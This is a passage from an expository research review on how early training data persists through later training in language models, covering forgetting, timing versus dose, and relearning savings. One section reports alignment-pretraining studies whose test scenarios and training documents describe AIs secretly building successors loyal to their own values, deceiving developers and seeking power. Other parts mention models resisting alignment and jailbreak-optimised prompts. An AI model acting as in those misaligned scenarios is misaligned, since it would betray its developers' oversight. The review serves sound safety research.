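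This comparison used a single learning rate for the chemistry stage. A lower rate usually reduces both forgetting and learning, so Feng and colleagues also tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs between the two. Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four of their combinations of music, chemistry and instruction-following data.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1-billion-parameter models and about 20 billion tokens. Early exposure again helped with music and with Tulu 3, a broad collection of example instructions and answers. For FLAN, an older instruction collection, it made no noticeable difference to the trade-off between keeping the skill and learning the new material. The steady trend in the smaller models is more convincing because it covers at least a dozen separately pretrained models, while the settings for the larger models list a single pretraining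 seed.

*Mix Early, Forget Less*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that adding relevant data as "a few %" of the pretraining mixture makes a model resistant to forgetting. The paper appears to be an earlier version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training they couldn't change. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on chemistry and measured how much it forgot of 50,000 examples from its instruction training. Among examples with the same loss just before the chemistry stage, the model forgot those the base model had already predicted well about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. This agrees with the experiments, but the familiar examples may differ in other ways, such as using more common phrases that the chemistry texts also contain.

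Their theory of why early exposure helps uses a simplified network. In its simplest form, one internal feature has two weights, a and b, which multiply an input x, and the right output is sx. The squared error is (abx − sx)², and its gradient with respect to a is

2bx²(ab − s)

The gradient for a is zero if b is zero, and the gradient for b is zero if a is zero, so a feature can't begin to develop when both are zero. If pretraining included no music, the second stage has to lower the loss by changing features that other text also uses. Both gradients are also zero if x is zero, so chemistry training can't overwrite a feature that chemistry text never activates. A model that developed separate music features during pretraining therefore keeps them, while a model pretrained without music loses its changes to the shared features.

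The theory assumes that missing features start the second stage at exactly zero. Weights in a real model are more likely to be small than zero, so long enough training on music could still build the feature. The derivation shows how early exposure could protect a skill, but Feng and colleagues didn't identify such features inside their language models.

Besides early exposure, the choice of training method can also make learning durable. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a method that steers training toward weights around which the loss rises only slowly. A short late phase of this training, applied to a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, reduced forgetting by 31 percent when the model was later trained on mathematics.

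### Timing or dose

The models in the first music experiment that saw the collection during pretraining also saw it more often in total. Feng, in *Resistance to Forgetting*, a progress report on the same project, gives the total as

music tokens seen = λP + EP

where P is the size of the collection and E is the number of passes in the second stage. If the second stage made ten passes, a full early pass would raise the dose by only 10 percent. Still, this leaves open the possibility that the extra pass, and not its timing, made the difference.

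Feng and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every model saw the music collection exactly once, with a share λ during pretraining and the remaining 1 − λ in the second stage. Models with a larger λ had higher loss on music immediately after the second stage, but lower loss after the chemistry training that followed. The amount of music data alone can't explain this better retention, because it was the same for every model and the share seen in pretraining had more time to be forgotten.

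They conclude that it is best to put some of the data in pretraining and some in the second stage, but they also report that retention kept improving as more of the data moved into pretraining. Dividing the data makes sense for a developer who also cares about the model's performance before fine-tuning. However, the split that gives the best performance at that point depends on the setup. In Feng's earlier report, an even split usually gave the best music performance after the second stage, while in the later paper, saving all the data for that stage worked best.

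The equal-dose test changed mixing as well as timing, because the early music text was mixed with web text and the later music text came by itself. Mixing may help a model retain a skill no matter when it happens. In the 135-million-parameter models, adding 1 percent of web text to the second stage also improved retention, but it had little effect in the larger models. A cleaner test of timing would mix the music text into the first half of pretraining for one model and into the second half for another.

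The right proportion may also depend on timing. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found a strong interaction between proportion and timing for code. Models tolerated a large share of code introduced early, but the same share hurt performance when introduced late.

The amount of stack data doesn't explain the stack results well. Shinnick and colleagues found that adding three more blocks during language training made a model better on two datasets but worse on MuSiQue than the initial block alone. A single block at the end, with the same number of examples as the warm-up, didn't help.

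Studies that aim to give practical advice often don't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its timing. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, recommends introducing specialised data "as early in training as possible", but its method also repeats the data during pretraining and uses it again for fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* tested larger models, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, and varied the amount, diversity and quality of reasoning data in pretraining. Shinnick and colleagues cite it as evidence that fine-tuning can't fully replace such data. That result is useful to developers, but it concerns whether to include the data in pretraining more than when to introduce it.

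### Model size and harmful early data

Early training can also get in the way of later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias and measure it as

Δ = final loss on the target data after training on other data first − final loss after training on the target data first

The experiments on small image classifiers used error rates instead of the loss. Some networks first learned arbitrary labels for pictures of digits or clothes, while others learned the real labels from the start. All the networks then trained four times as long, with real labels in three out of four updates. Among the smallest networks, those that had started with arbitrary labels remained clearly worse at the real task, even though they no longer reproduced most of those labels. In large enough networks, the gap almost disappeared.

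The larger networks also tended to use different internal units for the two tasks, while the small ones reused more units. Spare capacity may therefore let a network learn the second task with units that the first task didn't use. This is a correlation across network sizes, and Harwani and Zheng leave open why reused units are hard to retrain.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or another kind of data, such as code or Finnish, and the second half was mostly English for every model. At all three sizes, models that started with other data ended with a higher loss on English, but they had also trained on much less English. Harwani and Zheng tested a remedy, Exposure Therapy, which replaces a random 30 percent of all updates with English. The shares below follow from the published schedules.

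| Training order | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other data first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Other data first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

The English-first models had more than twice as much English training, which alone could explain much of their lead. More English would almost certainly have lowered the loss further, although Harwani and Zheng consider each half of training largely long enough for the models to converge. The largest model trained on only 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, roughly a third of a token, compared with 20 tokens per parameter in the stack experiments.

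The amount of each kind of data could also explain why Exposure Therapy gave the lowest loss on a test that was equal parts English and other data, since its training mixture was the closest to equal parts. A better comparison for the models that started with other data would be a model that skipped the first half of training and trained only on the second. Both would have trained on the same amount of English, so a higher loss in the model that started with other data would show that its early data had done harm.

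The language-model experiments don't show the harm shrinking with size, as it did in the image classifiers. But these experiments aren't a clean test of size, because the amount of data also grew with the models, though more slowly. If larger language models depend less on what they learned first, helpful warm-ups might matter less for them too. Jiang and colleagues found gains at 1.3 billion parameters, which suggests that this hasn't happened by that size, but frontier models are far larger and train on far more text.

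## Whether early data about values survives post-training

Developers use post-training to teach an assistant most of its conduct, such as when to refuse a request and whether to admit a mistake. By then the model has been trained on much text about how people and machines behave, including many stories in which AI systems deceive their makers. If that text still influences the assistant after post-training, developers could improve its conduct by changing the pretraining data. "Early" here mostly means before post-training. Whether the first part of pretraining matters more than the last part is a separate question with much weaker evidence.

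A test of persistence has to change the earlier data and keep post-training the same. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short safety judgements into both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. This produced a safer assistant, but it doesn't show what the pretraining change would have achieved alone.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. To measure the models' behavior, they had another language model write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend.

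About two thirds of the scenarios came from articles and podcasts on AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news stories, research papers and plot summaries, in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the misaligned one. One model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, about 1 percent of its data. A second trained on the same number of documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. A baseline model trained on neither set. For a fourth model, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI from the training data.

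Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of the article scenarios. The rate was 9 percent with the aligned documents, 51 percent with the misaligned ones and 31 percent with the filter. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining scenarios, which came from a textbook. The aligned documents still lowered the rate on these from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The misaligned documents made no difference on them.

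All the models then went through the same post-training. They were trained on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the baseline. Without a system prompt, the rates were 13.2 and 34.9 percent. The gap had been 36 points before post-training, so more than half of it remained in both cases.

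This was a fairly mild test of persistence. The models trained on more tokens of aligned documents than of example conversations, and the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by users, not deception or power-seeking by the AI. Post-training also didn't include reinforcement learning. The aligned documents had lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on personality questionnaires, but the same post-training removed most of that effect.

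Tice and colleagues trained only one seed per condition, at a cost of about $35,000 per model, so their error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt, not across seeds. In defense of this, they cite the PolyPythias runs as evidence that training is "surprisingly stable across seeds", and say they also checked the results at several points in midtraining. But the PolyPythias runs varied widely on measures of gender bias, which may be a closer comparison for a test of values. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so comparing them doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

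Variation between seeds matters less when the gap between two runs is large. Chance could explain the 21.7-point gap between 34.9 and 13.2 percent only if the standard deviation between seeds were about 8 points or more, by the rule that two single runs should differ by at least 2.77 times that standard deviation. A standard deviation of about 0.7 points would be enough to explain a 2-point gap.

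Tice and colleagues trained six models with aligned documents, varying when the documents appeared and whether the other data was filtered. After post-training, all six had misalignment rates between 12 and 24 percent without a system prompt, while the two models with no added documents had rates of 31 and 35 percent. One lucky run can't explain this result, though the six runs aren't independent repetitions because several share a checkpoint.

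### Throughout training or only at the end

Tice and colleagues also tested when the documents had the most effect, by adding them only during midtraining (the last 9 percent of base training) or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining (the last 1 percent or less). The table gives the misalignment rates on the article scenarios. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt. The baseline's rate was 44.7 percent before post-training and 34.9 percent after it.

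| Documents added | Aligned documents, before → after post-training | Misaligned documents, before → after | Gap between the two, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% → 13.2% | 50.8% → 26.9% | 41.6 → 13.7 points |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% → 24.2% | 67.2% → 44.6% | 61.2 → 20.4 points |
| Last 1% only | 0.9% → 15.2% | 73.5% → 45.7% | 72.6 → 30.5 points |

Adding aligned documents throughout training gave a misalignment rate of 13.2 percent, while adding them only in the last 1 percent of training gave 15.2 percent. With one seed each, that difference is too small to interpret. The first model also received about 11 times as many tokens of these documents, 5.5 billion against 0.5 billion, so any advantage might come from the larger amount. In the versions with filtered data and no system prompt, adding the documents throughout did worse, at 15.6 percent against 11.9 percent,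 but it did better with each of the three system prompts.

The last column of the table, which the paper doesn't calculate, gives a better estimate of the content-specific effect. The two kinds of document cover the same scenarios in the same formats and differ in what the AI chooses, so each is a control for the other. After post-training, the gap between them was smallest when the documents had appeared throughout and largest when they had appeared only at the end. About 33 percent of the gap survived for the first two placements and 42 percent for the third. If early documents had an especially lasting effect on the model's values, more of the gap should have survived in the first row, especially with 11 times the dose.

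However, none of these models received the documents only at the beginning. The model with documents throughout was still being trained on them at the end of midtraining, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the early ones. The two late placements differ in concentration as well as timing, because the same 0.5 billion tokens made up about 1 percent of midtraining but half of the extra stage.

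The researchers concluded that they should work later in training. In their 2026 post *Announcing Geodesic Research*, they write that they are moving away from full pretraining runs because "midtraining can do the job", which also lets them start from larger models that others have trained. In the study, placing aligned documents only in midtraining had been the least effective of the three placements after post-training, but it still beat the baseline by more than 10 points.

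### When the effect changes sign

Before post-training, the model that read misaligned documents throughout training was slightly more misaligned than the baseline, at 51 percent against 45 percent. Afterwards it was less misaligned, at 26.9 percent against 34.9 percent, and the order was the same with all four system-prompt settings. An early influence can therefore persist through post-training but reverse direction. A researcher who tested only the finished models would have concluded that the documents were good for alignment, the opposite of what the base models alone would have suggested.

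One way to describe what happened is to split the effect of each set of documents into a part that both sets share and a part that depends on what the AI in them does:

rate with aligned documents = baseline + shared effect − content effect

rate with misaligned documents = baseline + shared effect + content effect

This assumes that the two contents push equally hard in opposite directions. Solving the equations for the models that read the documents throughout gives:

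| | Shared effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | −14.7 points | 20.8 points |
| After post-training | −14.9 points | 6.9 points |

The shared effect hardly changed during post-training, while the content effect shrank to a third of its size. As a result, the content effect of the misaligned documents no longer outweighed the shared benefit. The equations can fit any four numbers, so they describe the results but are not evidence for a mechanism.

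The shared effect might come from practice in recognising the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues suggest something similar, citing earlier work in which toxic text in pretraining made toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards. A model that clearly represents misaligned conduct may need less post-training to learn to avoid it. But after the same post-training, the models that read misaligned documents only late ended up at about 45 percent, well above the baseline. Either the benefit depends on early exposure or it requires more than 0.5 billion tokens, and the experiment doesn't show which.

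Part of the change came before post-training. The rate for the model trained on misaligned documents fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those documents in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the drop. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice practice, so scores from before midtraining may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

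Position bias in the baseline may also explain some of the reversal, since the baseline was the model most inclined to choose an answer by its place in the list. Because the researchers asked every question in both orders, choosing by position pulls a model's rate towards 50 percent. To raise a true rate of 26.9 percent to 34.9, the baseline would have to choose about 35 percent of its answers by position, which seems too many given the small biases the paper reports. Chance is harder to rule out, since a standard deviation of 2.9 points between seeds would be enough to produce a gap of 8 points.

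An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, reported the opposite effect. After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents had a rate of 60 percent, compared with 46 percent for the baseline. That model was trained on the documents only during midtraining, so its result agrees with the midtraining row of the later table. The reversal has appeared only when the documents were included throughout.

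Something similar to the shared effect has appeared in a stronger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

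On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven tests of chat behavior, both altered models matched or beat the untouched one, and on most tests the two altered models did about equally well. The model trained on misaligned documents did best on a test that asks for advice in difficult moral situations. In tests where the models acted as agents, the averages for all three were statistically indistinguishable.

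OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures makes them more salient to a model, regardless of how the stories end. The content-specific effect apparently didn't extend far beyond questions that resemble the documents. This limits what a developer can infer from the original study's 9 percent about an assistant's behaviour in real tasks. However, the OpenAI experiment used fewer documents and added them late in training, so more documents or an earlier start might have had a broader effect.

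### Starting safety data at different times

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data entered training. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, example conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and pages with a special marker scattered through harmful passages. One model received this data from the start, one after 20 percent of training and one after 60 percent. Before that point, the two later models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe. A fourth model trained only on such text throughout.

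The starting time that gave the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests depended on how the researchers generated the models' answers. In ordinary sampling, the program picks each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam instead develops ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly discards the half in which the model assigns the highest probability to the harm marker coming next. The table shows the best starting times.

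| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics problems | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to get past refusals | little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the marker, so it makes sense that more practice with the marker helps. The internal measurements fit this explanation, because a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in the models that had started earlier. The last row fits it less well. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

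The differences between starting times were clearest after the further training on mathematics, which contained nothing about safety. This training tests durability, like the tests for skills, but the models weren't equally safe before it, so a model that was safer afterwards may have kept more of its safety or had more to begin with.

A later start also meant a smaller dose. If safety data makes up a share r of the text once it begins, and it begins after a fraction s of T training tokens, then

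dose = r(1 − s)T

The three models trained on the mixture with safety data for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens, so the one that started on it 60 percent of the way through training received two fifths as much safety data as the one that started on it at the beginning. It also spent longer on text without any harmful content. Sam and colleagues acknowledge the difference in the amount of safety data but say the results are "not monotonic", since models with more safety data weren't consistently safer.

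That reply rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but not that only the dose matters. An intermediate dose could work best whenever the model receives it. For example, too many stock refusals may teach a model to recognise the style of a request rather than its danger. The high points in the middle could also be noise. The study mentions five seeds, but for ordinary sampling these are five sets of answers from the same model. For the internal measurements, the captions refer to five training runs, while the appendix describes five fits of the classifier. Neither the sampling nor the internal measurements include the variation between pretraining runs, and each starting time appears to have had only one pretraining run.

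A factorial design, in which every timing occurs with every dose, would separate the effects of timing and dose. For instance, researchers could place either 1.2 or 6 billion tokens of safety data in the first, middle or last fifth of the 600 billion training tokens. Each fifth holds 120 billion tokens, so the safety data would make up 1 or 5 percent of it. A control run would use ordinary text in place of the safety data. If only the dose mattered, the three positions would give the same result at each dose. If early data had a special effect, safety data in the first fifth would have a larger effect than the same dose placed later, even though its effect would have the longest time to fade. The design could also reveal an interaction, such as a small dose that works late but not early.

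With three seeds, this would take 21 runs. Sam and colleagues used about 5,000 GPU-hours per run, and at that rate the total would be 105,000. Starting the middle and late runs from checkpoints of the control run could reduce it to about 69,000. Every model would then need the same post-training and the same further training on neutral data. The learning rate would still differ between positions, and in Bergsma and colleagues' placement tests it strongly affected where data worked best. Repeating part of the experiment with a constant learning rate would show whether an apparent effect of timing came from the learning rate schedule.

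### Do models spring back to pretraining?

Some researchers expect pretraining to have a more lasting effect than these experiments suggest. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term elasticity for a tendency of post-trained models to revert towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further. If they are right, further training could bring back an influence from pretraining that post-training had hidden, even if the further training was unrelated to that influence.

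Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Suppose that a model has to compress a large dataset of size N₁, such as the pretraining data, and a small one of size N₂, such as the alignment data. Adding a little new data makes the model slightly worse at compressing both. Ji and colleagues derive that the damage Δ is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

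N₁Δ₁ ≈ N₂Δ₂

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more. The study by Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens of base training and 4 billion tokens of example conversations. With those amounts, the fit to the conversations would worsen about 140 times as fast as the fit to the base training data, up to a constant factor.

This derivation considers a model that fits all the datasets together, so their order doesn't matter. Pretraining data dominates because there is so much of it, and it would dominate equally if it came last. The theory therefore supports a claim about the amount of data, not about when the model sees it. It also depends on an assumption about how common different texts are in each dataset, and Ji and colleagues describe this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

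In their first experiment, they fine-tuned a model, saved three checkpoints along the way and collected answers from each. They then trained later checkpoints to imitate the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The difference was 0.159 against 0.202 in one case, but only 0.1719 against 0.1721 in another. The earlier checkpoints' answers may be easier to predict, and the later checkpoints had already trained on everything the earlier ones had, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that something is pulling the model back.

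In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples of the first kind started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, and in versions of TinyLlama that had trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

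A model that starts higher can drop further, but that alone wouldn't make it end up below the others. There must be another cause, but it needn't be a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, because the second round of training pushed directly towards negative reviews or unsafe answers. More training on positive reviews also teaches a model the format of a review, which could help it learn to write negative ones faster. Training on neutral data would be a better test, because it doesn't push the model towards bad behaviour.

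Tice and colleagues ran such a test by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates stayed close to their values at the end of post-training, whatever data the models had been pretrained on. Even the rate for the model pretrained on misaligned documents, which had fallen the most during post-training, from 51 percent to 27 percent, did not climb back.

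The December version of the study reported the opposite, that two models returned to their earlier misalignment rates after about 120 million tokens of similar training. The researchers withdrew the claim in a footnote after a longer test with a slightly different mixture, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The mistake was easy to make because each condition had only one seed and the result matched a published theory.

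The failure to find elasticity in one experiment doesn't rule it out elsewhere. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause much more reversion than others, particularly those where the desired answer is far from the aligned model's own. Multiple-choice questions that the models were already trained on in midtraining may include few such examples. Stability under neutral training also doesn't mean that the behaviour is robust. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or sport, all four became broadly misaligned, and the model trained on the aligned documents was no better protected than the others.

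*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether a model that returns to its old behaviour has also lost the effects of the training in between. The experiment trained a model on positive film reviews, then reversed the training until its behaviour matched the original model's again. For one seed, the original model's average log-probability per token on the positive reviews was −3.000. After the reversal, it was −2.893 for a model first trained on positive reviews for 128 steps and −2.874 for one trained for 1,024. The 1,024-step model still gave each token of those reviews about 13 percent more probability, on average, than the original did. The paper considers this compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining can't explain it alone.

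## What remains after the behaviour has gone

When a behavioural test finds no early influence, later training may have erased the influence or may only have stopped it from showing in the model's answers. The difference matters when removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because a little further training may bring hidden knowledge back. Researchers can look for hidden traces by timing how fast a model relearns, reading its internal states, or swapping layers between models.

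### How facts can become hidden

O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, trained a model on new facts one after another and then asked about the earlier ones. For some facts, the model no longer answered any question correctly. But those it had learned from repeated statements still kept about 69 percent of the log-probability gain from their original training. More than two thirds of the model's answers about the forgotten facts gave the newest fact instead. Later training had apparently changed which fact the model recalled in response to a question, without fully erasing the old one.

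Training on new facts can also hide many old facts at once. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new biographies continued, then slowly declined. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the model must still have stored the recovered facts when recall collapsed.

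They explain this with a simplified network in which each fact has a key, a list of numbers representing its subject:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the same for every fact, e_i is specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Because all keys contain μ, training on the new facts also shifts the network's internal states for the old facts, all in the same direction, towards answers that are common among the new facts. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5, the other old answers score 3, and the new answers score 2. If the shift adds 4 to the score of every new answer, the new answers score 6 and the network gives one of them. The right answer still scores higher than the other old ones, so the network gives it again once the shift is undone.

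In the simplified network, continued training undoes much of the shift. A normalization step keeps the internal state at a fixed size, so a large shared part leaves little room for the part that identifies a particular fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them and training reduces it. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow final decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in the language model, the collapse disappeared. A persistence curve based on behaviour can therefore fall and then rise, and a single measurement near the bottom would greatly overstate the forgetting.

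### Measuring savings

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how to detect memories that a person can't recall. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and recorded how much less time he needed to learn them again. *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* puts savings at 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, 0.5 if it takes half as long, and 1 if the person still knows the whole list.

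Ebbinghaus compared relearning with the same person's first attempt. For a model this can mislead, because the first attempt may have started from random weights, and almost any training since then could make the second attempt faster. A better comparison is with a model that had the same other training but never learned the material:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps for a model that never learned)

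If the first model needs 800 steps and the second needs 1,000, savings are 0.2. Savings can also be negative if the earlier learning slows the first model down.

For a single fact, "never learned" needs a careful definition. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In the control condition, the model read about Myrorak's registry code and learned that zoridium was someone else's element, so it knew both words but had never seen them connected. In a third condition, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak.

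All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other facts before relearning the original ones. The facts they had learned before took about 0.7 fewer updates than the control facts, or about 18 percent of the just under four updates that a completely new fact required. Learning a wrong element first gave no advantage over the control, so practice at answering that question probably doesn't explain the faster relearning. However, the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and hidden a benefit from practice.

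The models hadn't completely forgotten the facts before relearning, since the odds they gave to the right answer were still about 1.5 times as high as in the control condition. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this statistically. The original plan was to wait until the models' behaviour matched, but the chosen limit was smaller than the ordinary difference between two models with the same history but different seeds, so no amount of forgetting could reasonably have met it.

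### A speech model that switched languages

In the language-switch experiment by Plantinga and colleagues, much less of the original behaviour remained. They wanted to imitate international adoptees, who can lose their first language entirely and still relearn its sounds unusually fast. One group of speech-to-text models trained on German for 8,400 updates, reaching a word error rate of 14 percent, and then switched to French. On French, these models ended up within 0.1 percentage points of models trained only on French.

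The loss of German was nearly complete, but the researchers measured it by connecting each encoder, as it changed, to a decoder from a German-only model. The result shows only that this decoder could no longer use the encoder's output. The encoder may still have represented German in a form the decoder couldn't read. A relearning test is less vulnerable to this problem because the model can adapt to whatever form the information takes.

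The researchers then trained the finished models on German until the models predicted 70 percent of tokens correctly. The table scales the number of steps that French-only models needed to 100. The middle figure follows from the published percentages.

| Training before the relearning test | Steps to reach 70 percent on German |
|---|---|
| French only | 100 |
| English, then French | about 98 |
| German, then French | 85.7 |

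Models that had started with German needed 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models, with a 95 percent interval from 12.3 to 16.2. They needed 12.8 percent fewer than the models that had started with English, with an interval from 10.9 to 14.8.

The comparison with English matters because the German-first models had also been trained on a second language and switched abruptly between languages, and either might have made them faster at learning another language. English is also related to German, so it could have taught the models some of the same sounds. The English-first models had all these advantages but were only about 2 percent faster than the French-only ones. Most of the savings therefore depended on early exposure to German itself, which the comparison of internal representations could not show.

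More early training didn't always leave a larger trace. On average across four pairs of languages, the trace in the lowest layers roughly doubled when first-language training increased from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, but had begun to shrink by 8,400 updates.

Plantinga and colleagues also removed the usual decay of the learning rate late in training. The rate rose for 12,000 updates and then stayed constant. All the German training took place while the rate was still rising, and the French training continued at the full rate. With decay, the German trace might have survived only because the last French updates were too small to remove it, so its survival without decay is more impressive. Removing the decay made the models slightly less accurate. Adding one pass through the data with a falling rate reduced the error on German from 6.17 to 5.34 percent of words.

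To locate the source of the savings, Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of encoder layers between German-first and French-only models. A plain exchange can fail because separately trained models arrange their units differently. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used a simple trainable layer to join networks trained in very different ways without losing accuracy. Plantinga and colleagues similarly retrained small parts at the edges of each exchanged block for 2,000 steps on French, with everything else frozen, before testing relearning.

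Exchanging the four lowest layers left the smallest difference in relearning speed. These layers process the audio before the model has clearly identified speech sounds, and the similarity analysis had also found the trace there and almost none in the eight layers above. The paper reports in one place that the advantage disappeared and in another that a significant fraction of it was lost.

Even a complete disappearance wouldn't mean that the lowest layers held the whole advantage. In an exchange, the German-first model loses its lowest layers and the French-only model gains them. Suppose that these layers account for a share p of the advantage and that the shares add up. If the comparison is between the two mixed models, then

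advantage left after the exchange = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

as a share of the original. This is zero when p is one half. If the lowest layers held the whole advantage, the French-only model with the borrowed layers would relearn German faster than the other mixed model. Swapping layers in only one model at a time, and comparing the result with the same model before the swap, would give a more direct estimate, though it would need a control for damage from the swap itself.

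### Early damage and critical periods

Plantinga and colleagues connect their results to critical periods, the stretches of early development in which missing or abnormal experience can do permanent harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for such periods in image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They first trained networks on blurred images, made by shrinking the originals from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained every network on clear images for 160 passes, the same number as a network that had never seen blurred ones.

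If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high. When the researchers instead blurred the images for a fixed 40 passes, starting at different times, the damage was greatest around pass 30, midway through the fastest phase of learning. Late blur had little or no effect. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate can't be the only explanation.

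The kind of disturbance also mattered. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels caused no lasting harm, and replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Noise contains no information about real images, whereas blurred images can train a network to ignore fine detail. The harm therefore depended partly on the content of the training data.

To see what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the output depended on the weights in each layer. Normally it depended most on the middle layers, but after training on blurred images it depended most on the top layer. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the pattern hardly changed if it ended late. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that critical periods also occur in much simpler networks that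 can only multiply and add, where they depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

Language models don't seem to have the same difficulty with a second language. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models with about 130 million parameters on pairs of languages. Some models trained on German or Finnish first and then on English, while others alternated between the two languages from the start. All of them went through 600 million tokens of each language six times. The models that started English later did at least as well on it as those that alternated.

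The models also rapidly lost their first language once they stopped training on it, even after 48 passes through the data. Adults who move abroad usually keep theirs. The researchers could make the models behave more like people by adding a penalty during training on the second language:

loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty for changing weights that matter for the first

With this penalty, the models kept more of their first language and learned the second less well. The result shows that reduced flexibility can produce both effects together, but not that flexibility declines by itself, because the researchers imposed the reduction. They also chose λ so that the models would end up about equally good at both languages.

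This study didn't measure savings, although one result may reflect them. After the switch away from English, scores fell less on English tests that involved fine-tuning than on those that didn't. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning lets a model learn from English again. Fine-tuning a model that had never seen English would show how much of the recovery was relearning rather than new learning.

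A speech experiment also found no critical period. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on recordings of adults talking to children and tested whether they could tell speech sounds apart. Models that started a second language later tended to do better on it, and models that had trained longer on their first language tended to lose more of it.

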